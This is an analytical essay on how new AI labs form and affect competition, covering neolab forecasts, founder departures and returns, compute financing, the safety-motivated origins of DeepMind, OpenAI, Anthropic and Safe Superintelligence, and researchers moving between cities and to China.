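On current evidence, hardly any of the labs founded since 2024 have become serious competitors. The most systematic assessment of them is *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch. It forecasts when each of six very well-funded labs will first have a frontier model. FutureSearch defines that as a model that ranks in the top five on a recognised index or, if the lab doesn't release it, one that independent experts judge to be of that class. The six labs are Thinking Machines, Discovery Loop, Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, Misha Laskin's Reflection AI, David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and Yann LeCun's AMI Labs.

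| Lab | Raised so far | Computing power at end of 2028 (median forecast) | First frontier model (median, with 80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | about $8 billion | 0.29 GW | April 2031 (November 2027 to July 2039) |
| Reflection AI | about $4.6 billion | 0.12 GW | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) |
| Thinking Machines | over $2 billion | 0.9 GW | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) |
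| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 0.16 GW | October 2036 (August 2029 to never) |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | 0.21 GW | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) |
| AMI Labs | about $1 billion | 0.03 GW | June 2039 (September 2030 to never) |

Two of the six have released general models whose scores can be compared with those of the leading models. Reflection's Beam 1.0, from October 2026, scored 30 on an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, where the fifth-best model scored 54. Thinking Machines' Inkling scores about 25 on the same index.

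The forecasts are one company's opinion, and their ranges are very wide. FutureSearch also helped write the timelines for AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, and expects OpenAI or Anthropic to have built superintelligence before any neolab has "anything serious". If progress is slower than that, newcomers will have more time to catch up. The definition of a frontier model also puts labs such as AMI that are trying a different approach at a disadvantage, because their success wouldn't show up on a leaderboard for text models.

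Spin-offs can do harm even if few succeed, because one success can matter more than all the failures. Someone counting OpenAI's spin-offs in 2022 might well have listed Anthropic as just another small research company.

### Founders who went back

Some new labs have already lost the people who made them valuable. Thinking Machines lost at least four co-founders within 18 months of its start. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, along with Sam Schoenholz, an early team member (Fortune, 2026). Lilian Weng announced her departure in July, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

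Large companies can also hire away a start-up's best people without buying the start-up, which Schneier on Security's *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* calls a "reverse-acquihire". In March 2024, Microsoft did this with Inflection, a rival chatbot company, hiring staff including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. Fortune called the deal a "non-acquisition". A few months later, Amazon hired the head of Adept, a company building AI agents, and part of his team.

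Noam Shazeer helped invent the transformer at Google, then left and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Google paid more than $2 billion to get him and part of his team back. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he announced he was leaving again, this time for OpenAI.

Not everyone who left returned to their old employer. Tulloch went to Meta, and Shazeer ended up at OpenAI. If everyone had gone back, the number of competitors would have returned to where it started, and the main effect would have been some lost time. A failed start-up can therefore be a slow way of changing jobs that moves know-how between large labs, even though the start-up never becomes a serious competitor.

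The time founders spend away may even slow the race a little. If the hypothetical senior researcher from earlier leaves for good to work on drug discovery and the lab hires the next-best candidate, the lab reaches the dangerous level about a month later. Critics who count every departure from a frontier lab as adding a competitor are wrong in cases like this, where the departure slows the race.

### Computing power and capital

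A new lab that wants to reach the frontier needs enormous amounts of money, and the established labs can raise far more of it. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November 2026 share offering, about three and a half times what the 29 neolabs covered by The Economist had raised combined.

Most of the money goes on computing power. Reflection AI rents most of its computing power from SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI, for $150 million a month. The $4.6 billion Reflection has raised would cover about two and a half years of rent if it spent nothing else. Either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice, so a competitor could in principle cut off most of Reflection's computing power. Among the six labs FutureSearch covers, Thinking Machines is likely to have the most computing power by the end of 2028, with a median forecast of about one gigawatt. OpenAI's Stargate data centre programme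 is heading towards ten gigawatts.

Even a lab with money may not get the chips it needs. According to Fortune, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic build their own data centres and also make deals with the big cloud companies, which may leave neolabs struggling to secure enough. Neolabs usually get around this by making a deal with a supplier. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia took a large stake in Safe Superintelligence in July 2026, which the lab says will let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Nvidia has also agreed to supply Thinking Machines with at least a gigawatt of its next systems from early 2027.

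A handful of chip makers, cloud companies and investors thus strongly influence which spin-offs get near the frontier. Spin-offs also need skilled people, but FutureSearch's median forecasts for the six labs in the table add up to only about 44 former senior staff of the three biggest labs by August 2027. Founders could still assemble a group that small even if the safety community withheld many recruits. Losing one of the few people whom investors will back with billions would make more difference.

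Many investors doubt that neolabs will cross the technical gap they face. Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital says "the vast majority of them will not cross that at all", in an article that Low (2026) reproduces.

The limits could loosen if one of the new approaches works. Flapping Airplanes is trying to make training cheaper, and a lab that managed it would need far less capital to catch up. The established labs would want the same method, though, and they could use it on far more chips. Klepper and Thompson expect other firms, including the parent, to imitate a successful spin-off, and they count this among the social benefits of spin-offs. In a race to build dangerous AI, such imitation could be harmful, because even a spin-off that stayed small might help the leaders advance faster.

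## Labs founded in the name of safety

People who worried about AI founded or funded four well-known labs: DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015), Anthropic (2021) and Safe Superintelligence (2024).

That doesn't prove that worry produced four extra competitors. A lab might have appeared anyway with other backers, or its founders might have done much the same work for an existing company. Even a lab that exists only because of worry adds little to race dynamics if nobody tries to keep up with it.

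### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the stated aim of solving intelligence. They didn't give safety as their reason for starting the company, although Legg called AI his number one risk for the century in a 2011 interview.

People who shared that fear helped fund DeepMind. According to Remmelt Ellen's 2025 critique of Anthropic, the investor Peter Thiel made the first major investment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of superintelligent AI, had introduced Thiel to the company. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype and now funds AI safety work, later bought a 1 percent stake. Ellen says DeepMind then lost so much money that it had to sell itself to a larger company. Google bought it in 2014.

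A 1 percent stake probably didn't affect whether DeepMind survived. Thiel's money may have, since presumably few investors in 2010 would have backed a company with nothing to sell that hoped to build general AI. But the three founders already wanted to build general AI, so people worried about AI at most helped them find money sooner.

DeepMind affected competition most after Google bought it. Some people who already feared AI began to fear that one company would control it, and they started OpenAI.

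### OpenAI

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's blog posts. A month later Altman proposed a lab that would start with seven to ten people, with a foundation owning the technology and safety as "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to all of it.

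The founders gave similar reasons when they testified in 2026. Musk said OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). He also said Google had all the money, computers and talent, with "no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman testified that he and his co-founders didn't think one person should be in charge of AGI (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

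People in a lawsuit have reasons to remember their own motives favorably, and the verdict doesn't settle whose memory was more accurate. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The emails from 2015 are better evidence because they were written before the lawsuit.

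These statements mix two worries. One is that a powerful AI might escape control and kill people, whoever builds it. The other is that it might work as intended and give its owner too much power. Someone with only the first worry should probably want fewer labs, while someone with the second may want more. The founders focused on the second in their emails. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of the co-founders, told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis could create one, and worried that Musk could too.

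Musk wrote in February 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news". In the 2013 racing model, distrust like this counts as enmity. Enmity that strong makes a race more dangerous and also gives people a reason to found a rival.

In November 2015, Musk told Brockman to announce a $1 billion commitment to OpenAI, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. OpenAI says that as a non-profit it raised under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from others, according to Fortune (2024). The total is roughly a seventh of the announced sum.

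Some of the other donors' money came from the safety community. Ellen points to a $30 million grant that Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, recommended. If OpenAI's totals are right, that was about a fifth of what it raised as a non-profit. Ellen believes the grant kept OpenAI running after Musk left and reassured safety researchers who had doubts about the lab. According to notes sent to Musk in September 2017, Karnofsky disliked the idea of a for-profit OpenAI and might give more if it stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million, though Karnofsky had made no firm commitment.

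The cause also helped OpenAI hire people for less than its rivals would have paid. Its first offers were $175,000 a year plus Y Combinator stock, while Facebook's AI lab had discussed $1.25 million a year with one member of the founding team. Sutskever testified that he turned down $6 million a year at Google. In early 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool", and told Musk that when OpenAI lost recruits, it was almost always over pay.

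So without concern about AI, OpenAI probably wouldn't have existed, at least in 2015. Altman testified that even with that concern, he almost didn't start it, because Google seemed hopelessly far ahead.

**What the founders would have done otherwise.** Sutskever would probably have stayed at Google, and several of his colleagues had offers from Google, DeepMind or Facebook. They would have gone on doing capabilities work, but much of it would have widened Google's lead instead of creating a challenger. In the 2013 model, a larger lead makes the leader more careful, though if Musk described Page's views correctly, Google might not have used its lead to be more careful.

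Musk might well have backed a competitor anyway. By early 2018 he thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google and that only Tesla had even a small chance of acting as a counterweight. According to Entrepreneur, OpenAI says he left planning to build a competing AGI project inside Tesla. He later founded xAI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that at the trial he argued that the only way to keep AI from killing everyone was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. So the group that set out to create a counterweight to Google produced at least two competitors.

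**How rivals responded.** On 11 December 2015, a few hours before OpenAI announced its launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone on the team "massive counteroffers" the next day. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each founding salary by $100,000 and asked staff to promise to ignore all other offers. Two months later Musk told Brockman to offer even more, saying that without the best people in the world they would lose to DeepMind. This shows competition for staff, which raises the cost of research without necessarily speeding it up. The only evidence in the emails for DeepMind's plan is what Altman had heard.

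OpenAI also helped its main rival directly by publishing. Sutskever told Musk in January 2016 that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it attracted recruits. In July 2017 he reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump, and that DeepMind's papers acknowledged it. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned Musk in January 2018 that Google could copy any published advance at once and run it at a much larger scale. He wrote that OpenAI might be "making things worse" if it couldn't seriously compete but kept doing its research in the open.

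Faster work on large language models is better evidence of a race. Karen Hao's book describes how Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, joined DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo he had brought with him. The memo was a case for building larger language models. DeepMind then put more resources into them because of GPT-3. Google's leaders held back until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when they declared a "code red". In April 2023 they merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI group, to build the Gemini models. A rival clearly sped up because of OpenAI, a lab founded partly for safety, though this took more than seven years from OpenAI's founding.

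OpenAI's founders considered the danger of a race. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did, and to help that project instead. This would typically apply if the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI also said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocating for safety would not be enough. The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic also chose to build AI rather than advocate for safety.

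### Anthropic

By late 2020 Dario Amodei and several colleagues no longer trusted Altman. According to Hao, they thought he had already settled how OpenAI would deal with Microsoft and release GPT-3 while letting people who disagreed believe they still had a say. Amodei raised the idea of leaving, first to Jared Kaplan, who had led the research on how models improve with size, and then to his sister Daniela Amodei, OpenAI's policy director Jack Clark and a few others. They founded Anthropic in 2021.

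The people who left had a reason to hurry, because their own research implied that the cost of training a leading model would keep rising. A new company that waited might never be able to afford one. One of them told Hao that they were "on a clock" if they wanted to start something. In Klepper and Thompson's model of spin-offs, people who expect the cost of founding a company to rise have a reason to leave before the disagreement gets as bad as it might.

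Hao accepts that safety was a real cause of the split but says the split was also about power, because Amodei wanted to shape AI according to his own values. She also argues that Anthropic ended up differing from OpenAI more in style than in substance. Anthropic's defenders dispute her reporting.

The investors in the initial round of $124 million in May 2021 included Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who has given large sums to AI safety. About a year later Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, bought $500 million of non-voting shares.

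Ellen says the safety community treated Anthropic as its own. Prominent members encouraged engineers to apply and wealthy ones invested, but the company then competed on capabilities. He believes that when Anthropic's founders scaled GPT models at OpenAI, and again when they founded a competitor, they brought dangerous AI so much closer that nothing they did afterwards could make up for it. He grants that Anthropic has released its models less recklessly than OpenAI, but doesn't think that is good enough.

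Ellen also sees the same pattern at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Founders talk about safety and attract money and engineers from people who care about it. The lab then needs far more computing power than those supporters can pay for, and comes to depend on a technology giant. DeepMind came to depend on Google, OpenAI on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon, which invested $8 billion. If he is right, supporters who lose faith in one lab help create another by backing the next group of founders.

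Tallinn replied to Ellen that Anthropic would have found the money without him. He wrote that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that if he and Moskovitz had stayed out, venture capitalists would most likely have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did several other OpenAI offshoots. He thought the founders might even have got a better price for their shares. He conceded that investors who shared their aims might have helped them recruit at first, though he wasn't sure. His impression was that the founders didn't want a venture capitalist's interest in profit to play a big part in their early strategy.

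Tallinn isn't a neutral witness, because he invested in the company and says the amount he gives away rises with his wealth. But later events support him. In 2024, Safe Superintelligence, another OpenAI offshoot, raised $1 billion within four months of its launch, Singh reports, and its named investors are mostly venture firms. Anthropic, however, raised its first round a year and a half before ChatGPT, and Hao concluded that nobody else, even in Silicon Valley, put unlimited money into scaling until ChatGPT had shown that it could be profitable. Still, Anthropic's $124 million was modest beside the $1 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019, and a team that had just built GPT-3 could probably have raised it.

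If Tallinn is right, refusing to invest would have affected what kind of company Anthropic became more than whether it existed. With ordinary investors, it might have sold products sooner.

Tallinn did accept one criticism as fair from the point of view of functional decision theory, which tells you to choose as though you were also choosing for everyone who reasons the way you do. If every worried investor thinks "somebody else will pay for it", they may all end up paying. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had declined to invest in Anthropic, replied that he didn't endorse using the theory here, because people differ too much for one person's decision to determine many others. He had stayed out mainly because he didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans or help with something he thought increased the risk. He also didn't want a financial reason to think well of the company.

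The Anthropic employee who told Ellen that many of his facts were wrong said the two also disagreed about more basic questions, such as whether Anthropic had published any important safety research and whether commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. The employee had written down conditions for quitting before joining the company and had added others since. These included Anthropic severely or wilfully breaching its safety policy, or misleading the public about it. Other commenters asked whether Anthropic had already come close to doing either, and whether the trust that appoints much of its board has any real power.

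Another commenter argued that people overvalue small delays, and that it matters more whether the people doing capabilities work care about the risk. This disagreement is as much about values as about facts. If an extra year before dangerous AI is very valuable, Anthropic must have improved safety a lot to justify any speedup it caused. But a second lab run by worried people could be worth some lost time if it matters most who is in charge when such systems arrive.

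Money aside, Anthropic probably wouldn't have existed in 2021 without concern about AI, since its founders' disagreement with Altman was largely about how to handle AI. But the founders had been leading OpenAI's work on larger models, and they would presumably have continued it if they had stayed.

Their departure could have affected the race before Anthropic had built a model. In the earlier example from the 2013 model, the leader has a capability of 0.8, the runner-up has 0.6 and the leader's safety level is 0.2. If some of the leader's best people leave to start a new lab and the leader's capability drops to 0.7, its safety level falls to 0.1, even if the new lab starts at only 0.3. If the new lab later reaches 0.65, the leader's safety level falls again, to 0.05. If the same people had gone into government instead, only the first fall in safety would have happened.

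Some evidence suggests that Anthropic hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI a year earlier, and that OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch their own within weeks. The report relied on people who were at the company. OpenAI also had other reasons to want a public test, and might have released something similar a few months later anyway. But if the account is correct, Anthropic helped prompt the release that led to Google's code red, even though it was holding back its own chatbot for safety reasons.

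Rivals also copied parts of Anthropic's safety policy, which is the effect its founders hoped competition would have.

### What Anthropic said about the frontier

In a March 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish capabilities work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude publicly only once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

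By waiting, Anthropic sacrificed perhaps half a year in which it might have been first, since ChatGPT didn't appear until the end of November 2022. But the same statement shows the weakness of this kind of restraint, because if a lab waits only until others have released something comparable, its caution lasts no longer than that of the least cautious lab with a similar model.

A month later TechCrunch described a leaked investor presentation in which Anthropic planned to build a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. Ellen objects that the safety community had to learn this from a journalist. He then lists ways in which Claude moved ahead of ChatGPT. In 2023 Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as many as ChatGPT. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which many programmers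 preferred for large projects, and in October it was the first to release an agent that could operate a computer's browser. Ellen concedes that none of these was a major advance on the state of the art, and that Anthropic had arguably kept its word up to then.

What Anthropic had promised is less clear. One commenter on Ellen's argument reported that Moskovitz sincerely believed the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. When the commenter asked several employees about this at a social event, some said it had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have described the company's priorities a couple of years earlier. Another commenter considered Anthropic's conduct a plain breach of promise.

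The 2023 statement supports the employees on the narrow question. It restricts what Anthropic would publish and, more vaguely, what it would show, but it doesn't promise to avoid training or selling the best model. The founders may have promised more in private, but only the people who were there would know. Still, if an early investor believed there was a firm policy, the company had either told him so or let him keep believing it. That matters for the critics' case because supporters who expected the lab to stay behind the frontier had based their decision on an expectation the company didn't meet.

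### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist when he helped remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He testified in 2026 that he had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year, and that Altman's conduct was not conducive to developing AI safely. He soon regretted the decision and voted to bring Altman back. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) the next month. His partners were Daniel Levy, another OpenAI researcher, and Daniel Gross, a venture capitalist who had once led AI projects at Apple, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*. SSI and NVIDIA's joint statement, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026), names only Sutskever and Levy as the lab's leaders.

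SSI says that its one goal and only product is a safe superintelligence, and that it will advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. Its plan to sell nothing before then should protect it from the pressure to release products, which Anthropic's founders disliked at OpenAI, but it doesn't remove the pressure to reach superintelligence first.

SSI probably did not depend on money from people who feared AI. Its backers include the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, and Nvidia's investment in July 2026 was larger than everything SSI had raised before, if Bloomberg's figure of $5 billion is right. Until then SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, and the deal helps Nvidia compete with Google as a chip supplier, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Nvidia therefore had a business reason, unrelated to safety, to help SSI grow.

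Sutskever could probably have raised a large sum for almost any kind of AI company in 2024. Investors were also eager to back Mira Murati's Thinking Machines, which doesn't make safety its only goal. Concern about AI may explain why Sutskever fell out with Altman and why SSI has nothing to sell, but it explains less well why he founded a lab at all. If he had stayed at OpenAI, he would have been racing there, because he led the research behind its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

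He would also gain if OpenAI succeeded, because he owns a stake in it that he estimated at the trial to be worth about $7 billion. A founder who owns that much of a rival loses less when the rival succeeds, which would count as low enmity in the 2013 model.

Nobody has reported a competitor speeding up because of SSI. It still had no product in July 2026, as Dina notes, and it keeps its research so private that even Nvidia called its own access rare. In the 2013 model, such secrecy can make other teams less careful, but in practice the big labs have stronger rivals to worry about. SSI may have a more concrete effect through hardware, because it has agreed to advise Nvidia on its current and future computing platforms. If that advice makes Nvidia's chips better for training AI, other labs that buy them will benefit too.

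## How labs come to exist in new cities and countries

OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence all started in or near San Francisco, and DeepMind started in London. Paris, Tokyo and several Chinese cities now have labs too. Some of these labs exist because experienced researchers wanted to found a company where they lived or grew up, and others grew stronger when people moved back home with experience from elsewhere. Large labs also open offices in other cities to hire people who won't move.

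### Know-how stays near the people who have it

In 1993 the economists Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson studied how ideas travel by comparing patents that cited an earlier invention with similar patents that didn't. The citing patents were more likely to come from the same country, state and metropolitan area as the earlier invention. Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean repeated the comparison in 2005 with more closely matched patents. They still found the effect for countries, but most of the evidence for states and metropolitan areas disappeared.

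Other studies attributed much of the local effect to people changing jobs and working together. Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut found that knowledge about chips stayed local mainly in regions like Silicon Valley, where engineers often changed employers without leaving the area. Stefano Breschi and Francesco Lissoni found that distance mattered much less once they accounted for which inventors had changed jobs and who had worked with whom. So a method used in San Francisco may take a long time to reach Paris if nobody moves, but a researcher who moves there brings part of it and may pass it on to other employers nearby.

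Founders tend to start companies near their old employers, which would normally keep labs close together. Steven Klepper found this pattern among Detroit's carmakers, and most of the labs that former OpenAI staff have founded are in the San Francisco area.

AnnaLee Saxenian's *The New Argonauts* (2006) describes how immigrant engineers in the United States helped build technology industries in their home countries. Many Taiwanese engineers had studied in the United States and stayed to work in Silicon Valley. Taiwan's government opened a science park at Hsinchu in 1980 and tried to attract them back. By around the year 2000, people with American degrees had started about two-fifths of the companies there. Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, founded the chip maker TSMC in Taiwan in 1987 with the state as a major investor. Fewer engineers went back to India at first,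 but some who stayed in California persuaded their employers to send software work there. In China, returnees started internet and chip companies from the late 1990s, often with help from local governments.

Saxenian thought Silicon Valley and Taiwan both gained. Taiwanese firms made what Californian firms designed, and engineers went back and forth. Frontier labs can't divide the work as easily, since they mostly sell the same kind of general model. A returnee who founds a lab in Beijing is therefore more likely to become a rival than a supplier. Saxenian's cases also took decades and a lot of public money, so they are a poor guide to how fast an AI industry might develop after engineers return.

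### Founders who stay where they live

David Silver led research at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. When he left to found Ineffable Intelligence, he stayed in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. Kahn (2026) calls this Europe's largest ever seed round, or first major fundraising, in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*. By September four more former DeepMind staff had joined him.

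Three of the four had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which matched the best human players at the video game StarCraft II. Constantin observes in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (2026) that the company is rebuilding a specific DeepMind team instead of hiring a general research staff. This should bring much more of DeepMind's know-how to Ineffable than Silver could have brought alone.

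Silver could raise money from California without moving there. Two partners at the Californian investor Sequoia Capital flew to London to meet him, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup* lists Google, his former employer, among the investors, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that Google will also provide the computing infrastructure. London has therefore gained a lab that has its own research plan but depends on a competitor's data centres.

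Mistral, the best-known lab in Paris, began in a similar way. Arthur Mensch left DeepMind's Paris office and founded it in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta's Paris lab, where they had helped build the Llama language models. Mistral started with €105 million in seed funding.

Yann LeCun left France for the United States in the 1980s and led Meta's AI research lab for more than a decade. He quit in November 2025 after disagreeing with Mark Zuckerberg about the future of AI, and based his new company, AMI Labs, in Paris. The company builds world models, AI systems that predict how physical surroundings will change. Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026) lists three other former Meta employees on the founding team.

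LeCun started AMI partly with Europe in mind. According to IO+'s *Europe's $1B AI bet* (2026), he has said the world needs an alternative to the dominant American labs, and that Europe has plenty of talent which sometimes lacks the right environment. But AMI also has offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore, and it launched with only about a dozen researchers.

David Ha and Llion Jones, who had both worked for Google in Tokyo, started Sakana AI there in 2023 with Ren Ito, a former Japanese diplomat. Neither Ha nor Jones is Japanese. Jones is one of the inventors of the transformer, so Tokyo gained a founder with rare experience because he happened to live there.

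### Branch offices

Mistral and Sakana drew founders from offices that foreign companies had opened in Paris and Tokyo. Such an office can train people who later start competitors, though it isn't a new competitor itself, since the parent company decides what it works on. Meta opened its Paris lab in 2015, and eight years later Lample and Lacroix left to found Mistral.

OpenAI announced an office in Zurich in December 2024, when it hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had worked together at Google DeepMind in the city. Google had spent years building a large research base in Zurich, so a rival that opened there could recruit experienced people without asking them to move. About half a year later, all three left OpenAI for Meta.

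Anthropic did much the same in 2025, when it hired Neil Houlsby from Google DeepMind to lead its own Zurich office. By the end of that year, Anthropic had also announced or opened offices in Tokyo, Seoul, Bengaluru, Paris and Munich, and OpenAI had offices in several of the same cities. Most of these offices seem to exist mainly to sell products and deal with customers and governments, so counting them would greatly exaggerate how far frontier research has spread.

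A research office can still affect the race by strengthening its parent company. If OpenAI could only have hired the Zurich researchers by opening an office there, its gain was the difference between them and whoever it could have hired in San Francisco, who may have been much less suitable. Google also lost three people it had trained. But the office didn't change the number of companies making decisions about safety or the number of governments with a lab of their own to protect.

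The Zurich case also shows that researchers can move between rival labs more easily once several have offices in one city. A researcher with children at school in Zurich might turn down a job in California but accept one across town. Know-how therefore spreads more easily among the labs there, as it does in Silicon Valley. Having several other employers to choose from may also make founding a new lab less attractive to a dissatisfied researcher.

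### Researchers who go back to China

Chinese companies have recruited some very senior people from American labs. The Korean journalist 이 describes several of them in *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’*. Wu Yonghui joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in February 2025 after 17 years at Google, where he worked on the Gemini models. He runs basic research in Seed, the division that builds ByteDance's models, and reports to the chief executive. Zhou Hao, who also worked on Gemini, joined Alibaba in early 2026.

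Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent in December 2025. At OpenAI he had worked on Operator, an agent that uses a computer, and Deep Research, which finds sources and writes reports. Tencent made him its chief AI scientist. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* reports that in July 2026 Tencent merged its language, image, video and audio work into one department and put him in charge. Someone in that role can use what he knows about an American lab's methods to decide what a whole organisation tries next, which is worth far more than one engineer's output.

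Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) give the best recent count of how many return to China, in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*. They looked at 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China and who, in 2019, were at American institutions and had papers at the NeurIPS conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Because the sample was only 100 people, the true share who returned to China could be between about 5 and 18 percent.

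Of the ten, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are now among the strongest that anyone can download and adapt. As with spin-offs, one person in a hundred can account for most of the effect on competition.

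A newer count suggests that returns have increased. The Financial Times reported in April 2026 that three headhunters in China and San Francisco had helped about 30 researchers move from the United States to China over the previous 12 months, up from fewer than ten the year before. The count includes only moves these headhunters handled, so the increase might be partly due to them winning more business.

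The two counts are compatible. Ten departures per hundred over six years is about 1.7 percent a year. If the United States had 2,000 Chinese researchers of similar standing (a hypothetical number), about 33 would move to China each year at that rate. Thirty moves in a year could therefore seem like an exodus even if nearly all the researchers stayed.

Researchers return to China for reasons that have little to do with safety. 이 reports that Chinese companies offer control over research as well as high pay, which can buy more in China after tax and living costs. Schools and family matter too. Sheehan and Zhuang also cite pressure from the US, including visa delays and a series of prosecutions, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt that the US government had racially profiled them. US policies have probably sent more researchers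 home than career advice has.

A city's existing industry can be a reason to start a company there. Xu Jiang worked at OpenAI from 2019 to 2023 and is named on the GPT-4 technical report. In 2024 he founded a start-up in Shenzhen that builds models for robots. Shenzhen has more than 100 companies making humanoid robots, and suppliers of motors and sensors are close by. He has brought know-how from a frontier lab to a new city, but his company is not obviously competing with OpenAI.

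Know-how that a returnee brings to China can also spread between companies there. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed division in a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). If Wu brought methods from Google, some of those people may have taken them to another Chinese company. There is no evidence that any particular method spread this way, but similar moves spread know-how in Silicon Valley.

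An increase in experienced people hasn't led to more frontier labs in China, at least recently. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews thinks that only about a dozen companies in the country can still afford heavy pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, and that fewer teams are attempting it. Returnees have mostly joined large companies that were already building models, so their arrival is more likely to narrow the gap between existing competitors than to add new ones.

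### DeepSeek's home-grown staff

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the strongest evidence that a country can produce a serious competitor without returnees from American labs. Its R1 model shook financial markets in January 2025. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people named on its first five research papers. Of the 201 whose affiliations they found, 111 had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been affiliated with an American institution, most for just one year.

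In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston added two more papers, which brought the total to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had never worked or studied outside China, down from 55.2 percent a year earlier. The number with an American affiliation had risen to 80, and most of them are now in China.

Zegart and Johnston worry that American institutions trained people who then strengthened a rival. They point out that the authors with American ties are cited far more than the rest. But the 2025 list of those ties consists mostly of universities. It includes neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, and Google appears only once, as one person's current affiliation. A year at Auburn University or the University of North Texas may make someone a better researcher, but it won't teach them how a frontier lab trains its models.

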